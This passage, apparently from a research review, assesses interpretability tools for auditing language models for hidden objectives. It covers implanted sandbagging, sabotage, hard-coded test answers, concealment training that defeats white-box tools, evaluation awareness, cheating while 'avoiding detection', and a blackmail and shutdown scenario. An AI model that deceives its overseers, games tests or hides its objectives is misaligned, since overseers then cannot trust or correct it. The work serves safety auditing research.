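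Each graph explains a single output token, so the auditor first has to choose a token where the objective might show. Computing the edges into each feature takes a separate backward pass, so the work grows with the length of the transcript. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 feature nodes, and a 10,000-token transcript has about 2.4 million. Ameisen and colleagues can save work by starting from the output and following only the most influential nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still list graphs for thousands of tokens as an open question, including whether a few tokens would dominate them.

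Feature splitting also makes the graphs harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the CLT grew. To make the graphs readable, they group related features by hand. The groups in the simplified diagrams therefore depend partly on what the researchers were looking for, although Lindsey and colleagues fixed theirs before running any interventions.

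For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits. They think there is a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing should make an auditor only slightly more confident that a model is safe.

### Right outputs by a different route

Even a graph with no error nodes could describe the wrong mechanism. A CLT is trained to predict the MLP blocks' outputs, and it can do this without following the model's own steps. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if it happens in the model, the CLT misdescribes how the model works.

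The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. For a feature $i$ with activity $a_i$, it is proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $W_i$ consists of all the vectors that the feature writes, joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, the length of $W_i$ is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features writing one such vector each have a combined length of 4. As long as the activities are small enough for the tanh to be nearly linear, the single feature costs half as much. The penalty therefore favours early features that write straight to late layers, even when the model gets there in stages.

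A small hypothetical network has four yes-or-no inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The final answer is yes for four of the 16 possible input combinations. A CLT can have a first-layer feature for each of those four combinations and write the final answer directly from those features, while other first-layer features supply the intermediate results. This CLT reproduces the output of both layers perfectly, but its graph shows the answer being computed in one step, when the network takes two.

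In an audit, the step that a CLT leaves out could be the objective. Given a recipe request, a model might first represent that reward models score chocolate highly, and then write "chocolate". A CLT could in principle represent this as a cooking feature that writes "chocolate" directly. The graph for the soup question contained such direct paths. Training plausibly built a fixed habit that explains them, and the interventions show that the bias features also mattered. But a shortcut in the CLT could look much the same as a habit in the model, so a graph from per-layer transcoders would be a useful check.

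To test how well their graphs predict what happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, and a deeper model gives the errors more layers in which to build up.

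Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise a more basic doubt about what transcoder features represent. They studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that closely match a single neuron, both in what they read and in what they write. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of late-layer features that match a neuron rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion one. Because these features are active often, they made up a larger share of all feature activity, which rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. They attribute the increase in matching features to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width.

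The remaining features mostly varied from one training run to another, and their effects did not match the MLP block's own response to small changes in its input. Making the transcoders wider did little to help. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained from different random seeds and found a close match in the other run for about 9,800 of 32,000 features, but for only about 22,000 of a million.

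Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as a replacement for transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained one small linear correction. The resulting model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than a transcoder model's were, although its reconstruction error was much higher. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse on both measures, and so did Shabalin and Piotrowski before they added the correction. This result could matter a lot for large models, because neurons are already part of the model and need no dictionary.

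However, neurons are much worse than transcoder features at picking out very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the passage that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons in ordinary dense models. For neurons in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more of them, the figure was 20%. The idea that reward models have biases is also very specific, so an auditor looking for it would probably still want a trained dictionary, even though the dictionary's rarer features are the least likely to reappear in a second training run.

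### Attention, open tools and larger models

Anthropic has worked on the missing attention step since the original study. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and to add the result to attribution graphs. Before scaling, an attention head decides how much token $q$ should take from token $k$ by computing a score of the form $x_q^\top M x_k$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. If each activation is a sum of features, then apart from error and constant terms the score splits into

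$$x_q^\top M x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^\top M v_j.$$

Each term measures how much a feature at token $q$ and a feature at token $k$ together raise or lower attention from $q$ to $k$. A term could show, for example, that a feature for "Aunt" raises attention to a name that followed "Aunt" earlier. The number of terms makes this analysis difficult. With 235 active features at each token, one head has about 55,000 terms for every pair of tokens.

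These methods have been slow to reach the open tools. CLT-Forge, released in March 2026, still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list tracing attention as an important next step. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying what individual attention heads do across many texts, much as researchers already study features.

Tracing without attention is now widely available. Participants in Anthropic's fellows programme released Circuit Tracer, an open library for computing attribution graphs, and people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote about it. Most of this work used small models. For instance, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B also uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", with some direct shortcuts. CLTs have had few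 applications so far. Draye and colleagues mention a study of how GPT-2 produces a later year than the one in a prompt and another of how models handle several languages.

Researchers have also extended tracing to images and begun to automate it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text, but relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, for that job, having it describe and group the features in a graph. The test cases include 100 questions about capitals, for which the researchers knew the expected middle step. Automation would help an auditor with hundreds of graphs to read, but someone still has to choose the prompts, and an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no expected middle step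 to check against.

Gemma 3 27B is the largest model of publicly known size in these studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's size is not public, so it may be larger or smaller. Neuronpedia offers a circuit-tracing page for Gemma 3 27B, and McDougall and colleagues have published a demonstration of its safety-relevant features and circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced a circuit in the same model using neurons instead of transcoders. They gave it impossible arithmetic puzzles and rejected its answers until it showed signs of distress, then condensed the exchange into a short prompt and found neurons related to apology and distress.

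None of these studies found an objective that its investigators didn't already know about. The distress study began with a behaviour other researchers had already described, and the hidden-goal study began with the full list of biases. Both McDougall and colleagues and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list auditing games among the problems they would like others to work on.

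## Auditing games on models of other sizes

Researchers have also tried sparse autoencoders in audits of models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B to keep a secret. Three other projects also used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Model size | Dictionary | How the researchers implanted the target | Investigator | Result with the dictionary |
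|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word and user's gender (Cywiński and colleagues) | 9 billion | Public, middle layer | Conversations that depend on the secret | Gemma 3 4B | Helped, but less than prefilling |
| Secret instruction (Cywiński and colleagues) | 70 billion | Public, middle layer | 43,000 examples of obeying encoded instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | Helped, but less than prefilling |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | Goodfire, layer 50 | Documents or conversations | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | Little benefit overall |
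| Sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | 70 billion | Used only after the game | Training to underperform without a password | Researchers who knew the answer | Some promise |
| Llama replication (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | Goodfire, layer 50 | Documents, then preference training | Researchers who knew the answer | One feature shared by several biases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 (Anthropic) | Undisclosed | About a million features, trained partly on the documents | Documents, then reinforcement learning | Human teams | Both teams with it won, as did one without |
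| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2026 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Undisclosed | Trained on generic text | As above | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | No reliable benefit |

Only two of these sizes are public, and one is about eight times the other. All four tests at 70 billion parameters started from the same model, so they provide little evidence of how results vary between large models.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is by far the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded answers as a solution to an impossible programming problem. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using 40,000 documents that described it in some copies and 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, in others. They then trained the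 models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The milder concealment training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Some concealment training was necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues report that without it, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%.

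An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited the models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in every setting except the default it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

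With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model writes 20 or 100 openings, the audited model continues them without the chat format, and the agent reads all the results. Two similar tools had the audited model write the user's messages (53.2%) or continue an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%). Without the helper model, all three tools did about as well as chat alone. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

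Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. They were one of five white-box tools, which use the model's activations. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The strongest were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and a form of steering towards confession. On models with KTO training, the five tools made the agent's results about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse on average.

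The dictionary helped most with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Some of the active features were for AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

If the dictionary made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this model was picked from 56 as a striking example, and the probability of at least one such gap among them by chance could be as high as one in three. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned the tool's filter on 12 models, including this one. The dictionary probably did help, because its features match the behaviour so well, but other tools helped more. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the scaffolded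 tools each found it in 15.

The design of the tool may explain part of the poor overall result. The agent couldn't choose which text to run through the dictionary and always received features from the same 50 generic prompts. If it noticed an odd answer, it couldn't look up the features behind it, as Anthropic's researchers had done with the omelette recipe. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and a generic prompt contains nothing that should activate the relevant feature. No white-box tool helped with that behaviour, but having the model write user messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

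The filter could also remove good evidence. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard features about low-level syntax, and then any token whose remaining features had no common theme. This makes the list much shorter, but a feature for a hidden objective could easily be unrelated to the other features at its token, as a feature about reward models would be in a recipe.

### From evidence to a hypothesis

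For the model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the dictionary included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the solutions were hard-coded.

Running the full agent is slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each tool output pointed to it. This is much easier than the agent's job. A feature for programming problems is an obvious clue if you already know that the model fakes its solutions, but otherwise it could just as well mean that one of the prompts mentioned code. A tool can therefore do well in this test without helping an investigator, a difference that Sheshadri and colleagues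 call the tool-to-agent gap.

Extra evidence can also lead the agent away from something it would have found by itself. Agents given summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing program, questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. A list of features could distract an agent in the same way, since it contains many plausible leads.

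Human auditors may be less prone to this, judging by a blind game on a newer model of undisclosed size. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless variants. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations per model, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and didn't stand out in the aggregate results. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

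The saboteurs had no training in concealment. The auditors worked from behaviour alone, so the game doesn't test sparse autoencoders, but its results suggest that the gap isn't specific to white-box tools. Better agents may narrow the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues chose it, and agents have improved a lot since then.

### Secrets and sandbagging

Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditors a much narrower question. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another answered every question as if the user were a woman (a man in some copies) but denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeyed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refused to reveal their contents.

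To choose which features to show the auditor, they multiplied each feature's average activity at selected tokens by a term that favours rare features:

$$\text{score}(i) = \bar{f}_i \, \log\frac{1}{d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active in general. A grammar feature with an average activity of 4 that is active half the time scores $4 \times \log 2 \approx 2.8$. A feature for women's health with an activity of only 0.5 scores 4.6 if it is active on one token in 10,000. Ranking by activity alone would put the grammar feature first.

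The dictionary consistently helped the auditors, but black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, gave the best results in every setting. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

A dictionary helped here with Llama 3.3 70B but did little for the same model in AuditBench, probably in large part because the auditors had different tasks. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditors what kind of secret to look for. The gender test had only two possible answers, so one feature related to women could settle the question. An AuditBench agent with the same feature would still have had to work out that the model was making an assumption about its user.

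Sandbagging, or deliberately hiding one's abilities in a test, is a harder case. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which a red team trained five models and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. In the first phase, after up to 160 person-hours, the blue team classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly.

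The red team had given some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. These habits caused false alarms in linear probes for deception, though the probes also gave correct warnings on one of the sandbagging models. A list of features from a dictionary might have had the same problem, since an odd habit should activate odd features whether or not the model is sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers. They describe the results as promising but found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them. The red team trained the sandbagging models directly to do worse unless a password appeared in the prompt, so the models may have had no general concept of hiding their abilities that an autoencoder could find.

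### The open copy of the Haiku experiment

For the Llama replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a short search that an outside auditor could repeat. They ran the model on prompts from its preference training, summed each feature's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn, and looked at the top 20 features. One was the feature that responds to several of the reward-model biases. Goodfire had trained its dictionary on the original Llama, without any of the documents about those biases, yet the dictionary still had a useful feature for the new objective.

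An auditor could read 20 features in a few minutes, so ranking wasn't the obstacle. But an auditor might have missed the feature's relevance because of its misleading association with chemistry. The researchers already knew the biases, and they didn't run a blind game to test this.

The replication also conceals its objective better than the original. Marks and colleagues got information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when they had Claude 3.5 Haiku write the user's messages, and in 11.4% when they had it describe the assistant in the third person. On the Llama version, both rates were close to zero after concealment training. The Llama version is therefore a more useful test for white-box tools, since an auditor can't learn the biases just by having the model write as someone other than the assistant.

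Other researchers have started to test auditing methods on the Llama model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a method that trains an honest second persona into a small add-on, which the auditor can switch on or off. The method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder dictionary.

### Why these results don't isolate size

Cywiński and colleagues got some help from a dictionary on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the AuditBench agents got almost none on one with 70 billion. The studies also differed in almost every other way, so the table is only weak evidence that dictionaries work worse on larger models.

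Even within the study by Cywiński and colleagues, results from the two model sizes are not comparable, because the target and the auditing setup both differed. The target differed partly because of size. They used the 70-billion-parameter model for encoded instructions because the task requires a model that can decode Base64. They chose a weaker auditor that couldn't decode the instructions itself and gave it five guesses, while the auditors of the smaller models had one.

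The way researchers implant a target can matter more than the choice of tool. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of AuditBench runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models with KTO. These models all have 70 billion parameters, but someone who compared a small model of the first kind with a large model of the second could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size. Some of these models may also be unusually easy to audit because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to weaken such traces in their secret-word and user-gender models by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data.

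Concealment training can affect white-box tools directly. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applies natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to the AuditBench models and uses a classifier to identify the behaviour from the descriptions. With one token-selection method, the success rate was 0.40 on models without concealment training, 0.31 on models with the milder kind, and zero on models trained with KTO. There were only five runs per model. If the same happens with sparse autoencoders, results could depend more on how well a model learned to conceal its behaviour than on its size.

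Concealment training can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the examples in their KTO data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Some models had therefore learned to follow an answer with an invented user reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An artefact like this could make a model easier or harder to audit, and could affect one size more than another.

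AuditBench comes closest to testing a second model size with a set of Qwen 3 14B models that have the same behaviours and were trained on the same data. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that these models show the behaviours and rarely confess, but they didn't report any audits of them. Even if they had, the model families and dictionaries would have differed as well as the sizes.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used some of these Qwen models in November. They selected seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough to meet preset criteria. They then trained each model on examples of a related behaviour, updating only a small fraction of the trainable parameters. At fractions of 10% to 20%, the models with a hidden behaviour learned noticeably faster than the original Qwen 3 14B. This method requires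 no dictionary, but the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. The selection step matters when comparing models of different sizes, since an audit of the smaller model may fail simply because its implanted behaviour is weak.

### What a string of failures is worth

Suppose an agent with a dictionary audits a model 16 times and never finds the objective. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{16}$. The largest $p$ that still gives at least a 5% chance of 16 failures is

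$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

Sixteen failures are compatible with a tool that works about one time in six. Ruling out a 5% success rate at 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

Success rates in auditing games can be low. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the natural language autoencoder's success rate in the 2026 Haiku game at 12% to 15%, four to five times the baselines, which implies a baseline rate of about 3%. At that rate, all 16 runs in a set would fail 61% of the time, so a small study could easily miss a tool that doubled the rate.

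More runs on the same model don't show how many different objectives a tool would find. A thousand failures on one model give a very precise estimate of the tool's success rate on that model's objective, but they are still a sample of one objective. By the same calculation as before, a tool that failed on all 14 AuditBench behaviours could still find up to 19% of similar behaviours.

Averages over many runs have the same weakness. With chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs in groups of $m$ carry roughly as much information as

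$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 896 runs in groups of 64 and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, that is about 28. The standard error of the 35.5% average then rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 9. Comparing two tools on the same behaviours removes some of this uncertainty, because an easy behaviour tends to be easy with either tool.

To see what a failed audit says about an unknown model, we can put made-up numbers on the conditions for success.

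| Condition, given the ones before it | Probability | Can differ between runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the objective in a form a dictionary can capture | 0.9 | No |
| The dictionary has a feature for it | 0.5 | No |
| The feature gets onto the list | 0.6 | Not with fixed prompts |
| The investigator recognises what it means | 0.4 | Yes |
| A further test confirms it | 0.9 | Yes |

The product is about 0.10, so a single audit would find an existing objective about one time in ten. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden objective. If the method never raises a false alarm, one failed audit lowers this to

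$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.90}{0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8} \approx 18\%.$$

Sixteen failed audits lower the auditor's estimate only to about 15%, because the first three conditions are the same in every run. If the dictionary has no suitable feature, for example, every run will fail. The chance of at least one success therefore can't exceed $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 27\%$. If the runs were independent, that chance would be 81%, and 16 failures would lower the estimate to 5%.

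False alarms make an audit that finds nothing even weaker evidence that a model is harmless. If the method also flags 10% of harmless models, a single audit that finds nothing leaves the estimated probability of a hidden objective at 20%, because that result is about equally likely whether or not the model has one. Measuring the false alarm rate requires harmless models, as in the sandbagging game.

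If the method never raises false alarms, it would have to find about 79% of objectives for one failed audit to lower the estimate from 20% to 5%. That requires each of the five conditions to hold about 95% of the time. The tests in the table don't come close to establishing this at any model size.

### An experiment that would isolate size

In a fair test, researchers would implant the same objective in several models from one family and give the same investigator a dictionary for each. Llama 3.1 would be a reasonable choice because its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were trained in broadly the same way. The objective has to be simple enough for the smallest model to learn, which rules out something like the Base64 task.

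Researchers should train each model until it shows the behaviour at about the same rate, including on cases held out of training, and confesses at about the same low rate. If they only used the same training documents for each model, a larger model might learn its objective better and seem easier to audit just for that reason. They should also train a harmless version of each model on similar but unrelated documents.

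The dictionaries are harder to match because there are two sensible ways to do it. The first is to train each model's dictionary with the same amount of compute. An activation in the 405-billion-parameter model has four times as many numbers as one in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the same compute trains a quarter as many features. The table assumes 40 billion tokens of text and one layer per model.

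| | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per activation | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Features for the same compute | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| Operations to train the dictionary | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Operations to collect activations | $6.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ |

For the largest model, collecting the activations would take about 16 times as much compute as training the dictionary. If the budget had to cover both, that model's dictionary would have to be far smaller still or be trained on much less text.

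The second way is to widen each dictionary until all are equally faithful to their models. The replacement test is a better measure of faithfulness than variance explained, provided the researchers run it on ordinary text and on text that brings out the objective. They could also compare linear probes for the objective on raw activations and on reconstructions. If widening alone isn't enough, they could allow more active features per token, though that gives the investigator more to read.

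The investigator might succeed less often on larger models when the dictionaries are trained with equal compute, but equally often when they are equally faithful. The obstacle would then be the compute needed to train a faithful dictionary, which a developer with enough money could buy. If success falls in both cases, something other than faithfulness must be responsible, perhaps feature splitting or having more distracting features to search through. If success falls in neither case, model size isn't much of an obstacle within this range.

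The investigator should also audit every model without a dictionary. A larger model may reveal more or less in conversation, and the quantity of interest is how much the dictionary adds:

$$\Delta(N) = p_{\text{with}}(N) - p_{\text{without}}(N),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each audit should use a fresh copy of the investigator that knows nothing about the objective, with the same time limit and with feature labels written by the same model. The layer should be at a similar relative depth in each model, and preferably the researchers would try several, because the choice of layer decided what the tools could find in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

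A result from only one objective could still be specific to that objective, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with others. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 30%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 90 independent audits at each size. Repeated runs on one model aren't independent, so each audit would need a separately trained model, and training 90 versions of a 405-billion-parameter model would be expensive.

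Researchers could learn more from fewer models by recording where each audit fails. Since they know the hidden objective, they can check whether the dictionary has a feature for it, how high that feature ranks, and whether the investigator opened and understood it. Twenty models at each size might be too few to show a difference in the final success rate, but enough to show, for example, that the right feature ranks 30th in the small models and 3,000th in the large ones.

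## Use on the developers' largest models

When a developer audits a model before release, it can't check its findings against a known hidden objective, because nobody has implanted one. Anthropic has still used interpretability tools on several of its strongest models. Many of the findings it has described concern the narrower question of whether the model recognises a safety test as a test. This matters because a model with a hidden objective can behave well during a test it recognises and pursue that objective afterwards.

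### Looking for awareness of tests

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did suspiciously well on Anthropic's alignment tests, with a misbehaviour rate of 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published that December, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model away from this recognition. They used a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's, then subtracts a multiple of the result while the model runs:

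$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v.$$

With this vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The Google DeepMind team points out that sparse autoencoders did not beat the vector. But the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, so they could write a pair of prompts that isolated it. An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't write such a pair.

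The 8% may also include side effects of the steering. The DeepMind team sees a core difficulty in showing that a change in behaviour comes from removing test awareness and not from disturbing the model in some other way. One possible control is to subtract an unrelated vector of the same length. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the original result is little evidence that removing test awareness caused the change.

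Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, describes how the company usually applies sparse autoencoders to safety problems. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features among the active ones. These often represent general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can then check other transcripts for the same features, or build attribution graphs to understand the behaviour more fully. The search therefore starts from something a person or an automated test has already noticed, as with the omelette recipe in the Haiku audit.

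If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer produces 100,000 feature activations to read, many of which concern syntax or word choice. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, but they still find it unwieldy to study transcripts this way.

One remedy they are trying is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the dictionary:

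$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t.$$

The researcher then has one set of active features to read per turn instead of one per token. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active ordinary features were about arithmetic and digits, while the most active turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying the right turn from a set of ten, with a score of 74% compared with 95% for ordinary features.

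Averaging over tokens should work better for hidden objectives that are active throughout an answer than for those active only at the moment of a decision, which an auditor could miss. In a 500-token answer, a feature with strength 1 on every token averages 1, but a feature with strength 10 on a single token averages only 0.02.

### What the newer audits found

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

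Such signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned a test. They appeared in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

The tool also provided clues about more specific problems. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's descriptions referred to avoiding detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The Opus case is closer to a successful audit than the others because the researchers started with an unexplained behaviour and found a cause outside the model that they could examine directly.

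By late 2026, Anthropic was scoring audit transcripts for test awareness more systematically. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

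| Model | Tool | What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steering vector | Effect of test awareness on behaviour | Misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sparse autoencoder features | Transcripts with worrying behaviour | Groups of relevant features, found with contrasting prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Natural language autoencoder | Test awareness and unexplained behaviour | Unspoken awareness; data behind answers in the wrong language |
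| Claude Mythos Preview | Natural language autoencoder | Cheating on a training task | References to avoiding detection |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Investigator with interpretability tools | Test awareness that shaped a choice | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% of transcripts, respectively |

In the post, cheema objects that these percentages don't show how awareness changed the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of all transcripts, recognises the test in a share $a$ of them, and never misbehaves when it does. Its rate in the remaining transcripts is then

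$$r_{\text{unaware}} = \frac{r}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.43$, that is 1.75 times the overall rate. But if the overall rate is 0%, this correction still gives 0%, whereas steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to 8%. Measuring how often a model recognises tests therefore can't replace changing that recognition and observing the effect.

Anthropic's overall view of risk has also depended on events outside these audits. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

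OpenAI has applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o in its study of persona features, but that was research on models it had deliberately fine-tuned, not a check on a new model before release. It has also reported that the written reasoning of the newer GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a finding about the model's text rather than its activations. Google DeepMind's team mentions its work on why models resist being shut down, in which it looked for small prompt changes that would stop the deceptive behaviour. Neither company needed a sparse autoencoder for this newer work.

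None of the results in the table measures how often the tools miss a hidden objective. A developer could estimate this by implanting an objective in a full-sized copy of the model, training the copy to conceal it and repeating the release audit. Anthropic has run part of this test in each of two experiments. Treutlein and colleagues trained saboteurs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their auditors examined only the models' behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested interpretability tools on an implanted objective, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from an earlier generation. Until a developer runs the whole test on a full-sized model, a release audit that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence that there isn't one.

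### Asking questions about activations

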